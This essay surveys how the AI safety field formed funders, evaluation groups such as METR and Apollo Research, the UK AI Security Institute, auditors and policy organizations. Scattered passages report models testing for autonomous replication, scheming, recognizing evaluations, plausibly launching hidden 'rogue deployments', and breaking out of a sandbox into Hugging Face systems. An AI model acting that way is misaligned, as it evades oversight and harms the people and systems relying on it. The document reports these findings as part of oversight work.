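# How the AI safety field has found and filled gaps among its organizations

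## What an organizational gap is

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and institution-building aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. Since about 2015, people in the field have founded dozens of nonprofits, training programmes and funds, and several governments have set up their own institutes. The field has far more money now than it did then, but many tasks that people in it call urgent still have no organization working on them.

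People disagree about where the AI safety field ends. The simplest definition includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that this fits badly with how the field's own researchers and organizations talk. Most of the people who found and fund these organizations care chiefly about the worst cases. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), lists three in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2025): extreme misuse, such as the design of biological weapons; loss of human control over advanced AI agents; and change so fast that it strains institutions and sets off security crises. It sorts the work into visibility (finding out what AI systems can do, largely through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or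 tends to do), safeguards (safer training methods, information security, standards, law) and capacity (the people and institutions to do this work).

The large AI companies have safety teams. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put Anthropic's technical safety team at about 40 full-time equivalents (FTE) and Google DeepMind's at about 30. Nonprofits include METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which does policy research. University research groups usually have fewer than twenty people. The UK has its AI Security Institute (AISI) and the EU its AI Office. MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact teaches online courses. Besides Coefficient Giving, funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Longview Philanthropy, which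 mainly advises wealthy donors.

People and money constantly move between these kinds of organization. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, for instance, describes the company's $7.5 million commitment to a fund for outside researchers, run by a team at the UK institute. In a talk at Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP), Ahmed and colleagues described a single community spread across the technology industry, academia and policy organizations. That community has also built much of its intellectual life outside the universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts. This probably helps explain why the field so often founds a new organization when a new task comes up, since it has no old profession or network of departments to hand the task to.

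### Gaps and shortages

An organizational gap is a task that informed people think is important but that no organization does at adequate scale. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders, illustrates this by comparing AI with older industries. Aviation has certification authorities and incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and disease surveillance, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance, but until recently AI had nothing similar.

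Because the definition includes the words "at adequate scale", a gap can exist even where some work is already under way. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, listed several "massive gaps" in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), including incident tracking and reporting, technology for verifying international AI treaties, and channels through which companies or countries could de-escalate a crisis. He acknowledged in a footnote that some items on his list already saw activity, but that it was far less extensive and sophisticated than he wanted. On this reading, a three-person project on incident reporting would not close the gap in that area.

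The definition depends on judgements about who counts as informed and how much is adequate, and nobody has a measure for either. The largest funder writes several of the lists of gaps, so it is easy to mistake that funder's wishes for the field's needs.

A gap is also different from the shortages that can cause it, though the two are easy to confuse. Money is short when an organization exists, does good work and could use more than it gets. For example, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that some conservative groups might do influential work on AI policy but be a poor fit for Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money. Such a group needs a different donor.

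A field has a staffing gap when it has jobs and the budget for them but not enough people to fill them. In *Resolution fka Sequent*, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues (2026) announced a large new nonprofit for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They admitted that the field has too few experienced researchers to staff founding teams, and that they might make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

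A shortage of ideas comes before either. Berger and Oehlsen recall that when their organization entered the field, few interventions looked obviously useful. They quote a 2020 post in which Muehlhauser could not tell whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. While that question is open, it is hard to call an organization that would campaign for such regulation "missing".

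The field may also lack people to assess grants. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argued that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually go unspent for another year. A commenter doubted this, saying they could name five existing organizations, including METR, that could each absorb another $10 million, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions using temporary assessors who study the field for a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that a good organization can lack money for several reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient, which are scarcer. Its next project may be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's bar. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant that nobody has had time to assess, or it may be waiting in the queue.

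Both sides seem to have a point. The queue and the unchecked claims come from a lack of assessors, but the search for other donors comes from an ordinary shortage of money, which no amount of hiring at Coefficient would end. None of the commenter's five cases is an organizational gap, though, since all five organizations exist.

A gap is a task that no organization is doing, and the shortages are possible reasons for it. Lack of money is a poor explanation when a funder is openly looking for someone to pay to do the task. Muehlhauser's explanation is that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, but this leaves open why such applications don't arrive.

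### The field around 2015

The future Coefficient Giving, then a project tied to the charity evaluator GiveWell, published its first survey of the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in August 2015. The survey's table of organizations working in the field lists only five. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised about $1.2 million in 2014, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a yearly budget of about $1 million. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the volunteer-run Future of Life Institute and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence were too new to have figures. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. The institute's request for proposals (a funder's public call for applications on stated subjects) drew about 300 applications for nearly $100 million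 in total. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records a further $1,186,000 to fund more of the proposals and describes this as the field's first formal request for proposals.

Coefficient Giving found very few researchers dedicated to these problems, and even fewer with real expertise in machine learning. It thought the existing institutes had paid little attention to AI as a weapon or a tool of social control. It asked, but did not settle, whether a philanthropist could help by funding doctoral and fellowship programmes.

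A year later Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, published an essay with the same main title, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). He saw "major gaps" and wanted more institutions with policy expertise to think through how governments and companies should respond to very powerful AI. He also reported few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones that staff could investigate and recommend quickly, and described senior staff time as scarcer than money. The complaint that a shortage of assessors limits giving is therefore at least ten years old. The 300 applications to the Future of Life Institute are consistent with this, because it had mostly asked for research projects, which academics could propose from their existing posts, while new institutions needed somebody to start them.

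Some omissions are visible only in hindsight. Neither document calls for an organization to test AI companies' models from outside, and AI hardware comes up only in passing, among the policy questions on which the Future of Life Institute invited proposals.

### How people fill a gap

Sometimes researchers leave their jobs to found the missing organization. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute when he and others from its alignment team joined with Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, to found Resolution. Irving and colleagues said that alignment had no large organization focused on theory. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* in June 2026, when Resolution was still called Sequent.

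Resolution's founders explained why they didn't use an existing organization, a choice most founders face. They argued that small theory nonprofits had not yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. Small groups also struggle to pay for the security that companies may demand before sharing unreleased models, and for the computing that automated research needs. Joining a company would have solved those problems, but the founders thought company safety research had narrowed to too few approaches, and they wanted to be free to warn the public if alignment turned out to be very hard. Coefficient Giving backed them with its largest AI safety grant to date. Their argument is persuasive on its own terms, although the post was also a recruiting notice. The founders came from two organizations already doing alignment work, so Resolution's headcount will overstate what the field gained.

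Timing can decide whether a departure of this kind produces anything. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, gave an example in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026). Two researchers were leaving a major AI company and both had other job offers. With a slower grant, Brewer thinks, there would likely have been no new organization. (80,000 Hours, a careers charity, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and the author's former employer.)

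A project can also grow inside a host organization and separate later. The host lends the young team its legal status, payroll and some of its reputation while the team finds out whether the work is worth doing. METR began as "ARC Evals", a project of the Alignment Research Center, and later became an independent nonprofit, according to EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has a similar history. Cari Tuna, who supplies most of its money with Dustin Moskovitz, told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that the couple found no infrastructure for donors like themselves. They set up a separate project with GiveWell instead of hiring foundation staff, and this project became Coefficient Giving.

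Sometimes a funder looks for someone to start a new organization, or persuades an existing one to take on the missing task. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and according to 80,000 Hours, Hazell's advice and grant persuaded it to go ahead.

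Finally, a government or a company may build the function itself. When governments set up AI safety institutes, they needed hundreds of people with technical governance experience. 80,000 Hours reports that many of the recruits had gained that experience in nonprofits and on grant-funded fellowships. Governments could move fast partly because donors had already paid for the training. Companies can also build a great deal themselves, but they can't supply third-party evaluations of their own models, because someone other than the developer has to run those.

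### Passive and active grantmaking

In passive grantmaking, a funder judges the applications and renewals it receives, so it can only pay for work that somebody has thought to propose. A request for proposals goes a little further because the funder picks the subject, but it still relies on people choosing to apply.

In active grantmaking, as Muehlhauser describes it, the funder scopes a project that would fill a critical gap, headhunts a suitable founder, and convinces that person to take the money and build it, reshaping the plan around the founder's strengths and views. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications does. Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient Giving closed one of its requests for proposals in 2026 to free people for this work. By September it had gone further. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes creating organizations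 that should exist but don't as part of a Coefficient grantmaker's job. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched the same day, adds talent scouts, a bounty for referring a successful founder, and pitch days.

Muehlhauser thinks the method has worked very well so far, but his 2025 post names no projects that came of it, so readers can't check this from the post. A more serious worry is that active grantmaking makes the field's shape depend on one funder's priorities. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the value of technical safety research, and said it was glad that a smaller independent fund had been paying for some of that research in the meantime. A funder that is slow to fund an area will probably also be slow to recruit founders for it.

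### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on which gaps existed, who filled them and which stayed open. Each has a characteristic weakness.

- Founding histories come mostly from the founders of organizations that survived.
- Headcounts such as McAleese's cover people at organizations known for AI safety, and miss researchers who do the same work elsewhere under another label.
- Funders' records leave out nonpublic grants and can count the same money twice when one fund pays another, as the compiler of the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) warns.
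- Interviews miss the people who refuse them: Karnofsky asked 35 AI researchers to talk and 25 did, and a few prominent likely sceptics were among those who declined.
- Published lists of wanted projects record what a funder would like to pay for, and in Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* the funder cautions that a listed problem may already have people working on it.

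## How evaluation organizations were founded

When Coefficient Giving's staff surveyed AI risk in 2015 and 2016, they did not call for outside testing of AI companies' models. By the end of 2023, two nonprofits and a government institute had taken on this work: METR in California, Apollo Research in London, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. All three started within about two years of each other, and their early documents largely explain the timing.

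### Why the need appeared in 2022 and 2023

Models had become capable enough for tests of dangerous abilities to be informative. ARC Evals, the project that became METR, tested for "autonomous replication", a model's ability to keep itself running on a cloud server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. In 2015, no model existed that anyone could have tested for this. When ARC Evals launched its first home page, the best public models still failed at fairly basic steps, but the team expected models to keep improving and didn't think waiting to see was good enough.

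Some companies also wanted the tests. ARC Evals' first partners were Anthropic and OpenAI, and its founder, Beth Barnes, said in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) that the team evaluated GPT-4 before its release.

Companies then began to adopt policies that made their decisions depend on test results. In September 2023 METR, still under its old name, described the basic parts of a "responsible scaling policy", in which a developer says in advance which protections it will put in place if tests show that a model has reached a given level of ability. By February 2025 METR could list safety policies from eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These policies only work if somebody can run the tests, so each one added to the demand for evaluators. Because METR had helped to create that demand, the policies are weaker evidence of an independent need for evaluators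 than they seem.

Governments had almost nobody who could test AI models. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the UK body that became the AI Safety Institute, argued that a neutral third party had to develop the evaluations, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Computer Weekly quoted the taskforce as saying that its researchers had over 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI, a tenfold increase in 11 weeks. That implies the British government had started with about five years of such experience, possibly all from one person.

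### METR

Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and left OpenAI in 2022 to form ARC Evals, according to PrivacyTools' copy of METR's Wikipedia entry. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hosted the project. ARC's head, Paul Christiano, advised it, as did Holden Karnofsky of the organization now called Coefficient Giving. ARC Evals described itself as a small team of employees and contractors, kept largely separate from ARC's other research.

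In its early tests, ARC Evals gave a model a task, such as installing a language model on a server, and repeatedly asked it for its next action. It also let the model run code and control a web browser. The researchers carried out actions that were safe and legal and sent back the results, but simulated the results of actions that could do harm. When a model tried to email someone, for example, a researcher received the message and wrote the reply. The team then looked at where the model got stuck and made small changes to the setup to see if the model could get further. ARC Evals admitted that it had not yet completed an evaluation it would call authoritative.

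The hard part of designing an evaluation is turning a feared event into a test that someone can run. Barnes told Filan that METR starts with a story of how something very bad might happen, works out what a model would have to do in it, and turns those activities into tasks. The most realistic task might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, so METR also looks for shorter and cheaper ones, though these lose realism as they depart from the original story. Tasks can also fail for mundane reasons. An Anthropic engineer who tried one got no score after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. If a model had done the same, the testers might have concluded that it lacked the ability.

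ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave its host organization, and it became a separate nonprofit called METR that December. The first large funding in METR's public list of updates came ten months later. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that METR's share was about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

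METR's work has expanded beyond its original tests. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before deployment, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, stress-tested both companies' systems for monitoring their AI agents, and gave evidence to the US Senate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Based on this access, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

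### Apollo Research

In May 2023, Apollo Research (2023) announced that it would study deception, by which it meant models that appear to share their developers' aims but don't. Its founders chose this focus because they thought deception was an important step in many catastrophic scenarios and that detecting it was the most tractable part of the problem.

Apollo Research's founders wanted to detect deception by looking inside the model, which is the aim of interpretability research. *Announcing Apollo Research* explains that they judged interpretability not yet able to cope with state-of-the-art models, so they set up one team to improve it and another to test behaviour, and hoped to combine the two later.

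Apollo Research received its first funding almost immediately. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and its *Apollo Research general support* records a further $2,178,700. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as fiscal sponsor, so Apollo could take donations under an existing 501(c)(3). Apollo's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, an appeal for about $600,000, put the cost of each new technical hire at $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including computing and visas. At that rate, the first grant would have paid for six to ten people for one year.

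Marius Hobbhahn led Apollo as chief executive, with Lee Sharkey and Chris Akin. According to *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, the 2023 team also had a full-time policy employee, whose work included helping to build "an adequate AI auditing ecosystem". So within months of starting, Apollo thought its own tests wouldn't be enough without other auditors and rules. Apollo worked from a co-working space in Whitechapel, where a reporter for Prospect's *Can we make AI safe* met Hobbhahn, then 27.

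Apollo's first customer was probably the British government. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the UK institute contracted Apollo to build deception evaluations. This fits with *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the second progress report by the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, which counted 11 partner organizations and listed deceptive behaviour among their subjects. One of Apollo's tests may also have changed a release. According to the same site, Apollo found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and recommended against releasing it, and Anthropic's later changes halved the rate of scheming.

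By late 2026, Apollo offered a monitoring tool called Watcher, Hobbhahn had testified in the Senate, and OpenAI had agreed to let an Apollo team work inside the company.

### The AI Security Institute

The British government set up its own evaluator, a taskforce chaired from June 2023 by Hogarth, a technology investor. The taskforce described itself as "a start-up inside government" with a mission from the prime minister. Its first recruits had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

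The taskforce got early access to AI models because the prime minister had asked for it. By September 2023, when the taskforce published its first progress report, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to giving its researchers deep access to their models. The taskforce also worked with the data science team at Downing Street to get its researchers computing power. A new nonprofit would have struggled to get model access or computing power so quickly.

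The taskforce relied on outside experts while it built its own team. techUK's *First progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists partners including RAND, Redwood Research, the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific and the security firm Trail of Bits. Hogarth reported that the taskforce's research team had tripled by its second report. The institute began testing models in November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* records. It had also announced an office in San Francisco and publicly released its testing software, Inspect.

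The UK AI Security Institute spent two years testing before it released its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models.

### Later entrants

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads an AI safety group at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce to supply better tools. *Introducing Transluce* describes an independent lab that would build open, scalable technology for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest. One early release lets users see which groups of a model's neurons respond to a prompt, and suppress them. In its appeal for donations, Transluce argued that they would let it put the public interest first when commercial incentives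 conflicted with it.

By November 2026 OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

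The gap has narrowed a lot, but the evaluators still depend on the companies for most of what they see. An incident in the summer of 2026 made this dependence more obvious.

### Access by consent

OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems, as IT Brief New Zealand reported. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research then investigated, and published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

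AI had no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators, whom airlines can't refuse, so the investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation and on three people being free to do it. METR had published an outline of the questions such an investigation should cover, and the access it might need, only four weeks before. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber evaluations and found incidents too. Like OpenAI, it decided for itself whom to contact, and it entered discussions with METR.

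The incident also strengthened an argument for placing evaluators inside companies. External testers had usually worked on a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk also depends on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and nobody can check those by testing a model. Apollo also worried that models may recognize when they are being evaluated.

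Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. In October, Anthropic brought in a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

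METR's first big report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it did so.

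This is a real concession by Anthropic, and the reason it gave is plausible. Even so, readers know what METR concluded but cannot check most of the grounds for it. They have to trust METR, so its independence matters a great deal.

OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are narrower in some respects. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to attest. METR's first alignment assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest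 of its kind so far, and METR sets its own priorities within that run.

Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an employee's access isn't normally limited to a list of agreed questions. The pilot may lead to more.

### The critics and the evaluators' answers

The harshest criticism of the new arrangements came from *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argued that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and can lose whatever authority it has if Anthropic revokes it. As evidence of closeness, Gyges cited METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit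 would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thought that many METR employees would fail such a test.

METR answers partly with candour, which Gyges acknowledged. It also tells donors that it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. Anthropic says that evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

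These rules address financial ties much better than social ones. Disclosing a social tie lets readers discount a finding but doesn't remove the tie. Evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment also depend on the company operationally while they are there.

A stricter rule against social ties would probably exclude many of the best-qualified auditors. The people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have often worked at the companies that build them, as Barnes and some of the British taskforce's first researchers had. Accountancy has enough accountants to work under its rule, but there are few qualified AI auditors.

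Another objection is that the evaluators appointed themselves. No legislature asked Barnes or Hobbhahn to oversee anyone, and the companies now choose among the groups that happened to form. The headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the question of who picks the watchdogs. ARC Evals had given its answer when it started, arguing that if a model brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to build or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it".

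That is a good argument for having an outside evaluator, but it doesn't show that the evaluator should be METR. Open methods help more, because they let people who distrust an evaluator repeat its work, and here Inspect and Transluce's tools count in the evaluators' favour. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. However, nobody outside can repeat the redacted parts of METR's assessment. And although the British institute answers to an elected government, it also relied on companies' voluntary commitments for its first access.

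The critics are right that evaluators have no authority to stop a training run or a release. Evaluators can publish, and they can say what a company would not let them publish.

### Too few auditors

Demand for auditors is about to rise sharply. In September 2026 six US companies signed a White House accord with voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In early December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

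It isn't clear whom they will hire. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each, and each covers only part of what an auditor might examine. If all six companies wanted two such teams, they would need about 70 people. That is only a rough guess at what the accord implies, but it is more than twice the technical staff the British institute had in May 2024, after nearly a year of fast hiring with government backing.

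Large firms such as Accenture can supply staff faster than nonprofits can, but those staff may not be able to find the faults that matter. Barnes told Filan that tests become harder to build as they require more specialized knowledge, because only a few top engineers can check them. An auditor without that knowledge may confirm only that a company followed its own checklist.

Evaluators must also be able to keep secrets. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, they probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If an evaluator had deeper access to models, a similar theft could do much more harm, and a small nonprofit has to pay for the security to prevent it.

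### Who pays, and who sets the standard

Each source of funding has its own problem. METR relies on donations, but its own rule makes it turn away some of the people most likely to give. Taxpayers fund the British institute, whose priorities can change with the government. A company can pay for its own auditor, as listed companies do in finance, but then the auditor may fear losing the client. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work at OpenAI looked much like contract work. An auditor is also in an awkward position if its client can afford to buy it, even if it refuses to sell. Mowshowitz's post cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

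A lack of money is still a poor explanation for the remaining gaps in outside evaluation. METR's $71 million suggests that donors will now fund it on a scale that would have been hard to imagine in 2015. But donors can't buy evaluators a right of entry, and experienced auditors take years to train.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that relates to both problems. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had discussed it before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026. The companies are modeling the body on FINRA, the organization through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards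 for testing AI models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight for their planned standards body. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against an industry body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Others think such a body would be too weak. Bill Gates, for instance, said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

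Certification could ease the shortage of auditors, since training programmes and large firms would know what skills a qualified auditor needs. It could also complicate the question of who chooses the auditors, because the audited companies would have founded the body that decides who may audit them. FINRA works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can overrule it. The companies' current plan includes no regulator with that power, and they have not said what the new body could do to a member that broke its rules.

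## How policy organizations were founded

Only a government can force a company to act when an evaluator reports that its model is dangerous. AI safety donors have tried to influence governments in two waves. From 2017, they paid mostly for research institutes and for experts to work inside government. From 2023, new groups asked legislators to pass particular laws, and by 2026 political committees concerned with AI safety were spending on elections.

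People in the field disagree about whether the second wave was badly underfunded. The dispute is unusually well documented because the Center for AI Policy, an early advocacy group in Washington, ran out of money in 2025 and its director published seven long posts about why.

### Research institutes and experts in government

Karnofsky had asked for new policy institutions in 2016, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was one of the first. According to GovAI, it succeeded an Oxford programme founded in 2017 and a group at Yale. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute. It left the institute in 2021, when Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind and the university would not allow him to hold both posts. GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) by July 2022,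 and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Luke Muehlhauser, who later argued for active grantmaking, investigated the grant. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* quotes Matheny as saying, "There's huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply." According to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, by 2022 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and over $100 million available for the following five years.

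Other organizations bring expertise to policymakers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began in 2023 under Rethink Priorities, the charity that also sponsored Apollo Research. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the government on extreme risks, including those from AI.

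Starting with research was reasonable because, as late as 2020, Muehlhauser could not tell whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk, and a funder with that uncertainty has no law to campaign for. Research is also safer to fund. Besides wasting money, as a bad paper does, a bad campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or leave the country with a flawed law that Congress never repeals.

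### A group that asked for a law

In spring 2023, warnings from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and from Sam Altman alarmed Congress. Jason Green-Lowe, who became executive director of the Center for AI Policy, thinks the field wasted that opportunity because it had no concrete policy to offer and no network of advocates to support one. The center launched that June to provide both. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring* pointed out that many organizations were developing ideas and building influence to use later. The new center would draft legislation and lobby for it immediately, and would openly tell policymakers that its reason was the risk of human extinction.

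It published a model bill in April 2024. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to undergo private audits, and would create a small federal office that could block a system's release if it thought the audit inadequate. It also covered legal liability, the monitoring of large data centres, and emergency powers for when a system was escaping human control. In December 2026, six AI companies agreed to hire external auditors, which was a voluntary version of the bill's main idea without a federal office that could block releases.

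Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years. Three offices accepted the center's edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed, in a Congress that passed very little. The center also endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of one, the Nucleic Acid Screening Act. That bill would have spent $5 million on developing customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. The absence of other listed endorsers may be the best single piece of evidence that an advocacy gap existed, because the bill was cheap, Green-Lowe describes it as relatively uncontroversial, and people in AI safety had been worrying about engineered pathogens for years.

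Other advocacy groups chose different niches, which a former employee of the center describes in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to be Washington's one-stop shop for AI policy. It works on present harms as well as catastrophic ones and has the largest team. Open Philanthropy recommended a significant contribution to it.
- Encode, which students founded in 2020, takes a more grassroots approach. It co-sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and has had grants from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
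- The Secure AI Project works on state laws. It co-sponsored California's SB 53 and worked closely with the legislators behind New York's RAISE Act.

ControlAI, founded in 2023, briefs legislators on the danger of superintelligence. It began this work in Britain. By mid-2026, one ControlAI organizer in Canada had persuaded a cross-party group of MPs to go on record about the danger, and parliamentary hearings followed.

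The Center for AI Policy concentrated on Congress because Green-Lowe expected federal politicians to override any state law that mattered. That expectation now looks too pessimistic because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law in 2025, the year the center closed.

### How the money ran out

In 2024 the center could raise money more easily than it could hire. Green-Lowe recalls that donors wrote six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls, and that finding and recruiting one new employee took about 80 hours while raising that person's salary for a year took about one. The center reached its full size of ten people in January 2025, on a budget of $1.6 million a year. (CSET's founding grant came to $11 million a year.)

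About a year after the center had been short of people, its funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and five other funders declined to help. By May the center had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month. Green-Lowe appealed to the public but didn't raise enough.

None of the funders gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism. Some thought other opportunities were more promising, some no longer saw politics as an effective way to promote AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that the center wasn't worth funding.

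### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe's series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, treats the closure as one result of a general mistake. Its main evidence is a count of people working on US AI governance in 2025: 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

To get these numbers, Green-Lowe went through organizations' websites and LinkedIn pages and classified people by job title. "Policy analyst" and "fellow" counted as research, and "communications director" and "government relations associate" as advocacy. Green-Lowe divided managers and support staff between the two categories in proportion to the work they supported, and left out government employees, most professors, and anyone in technical research or field-building.

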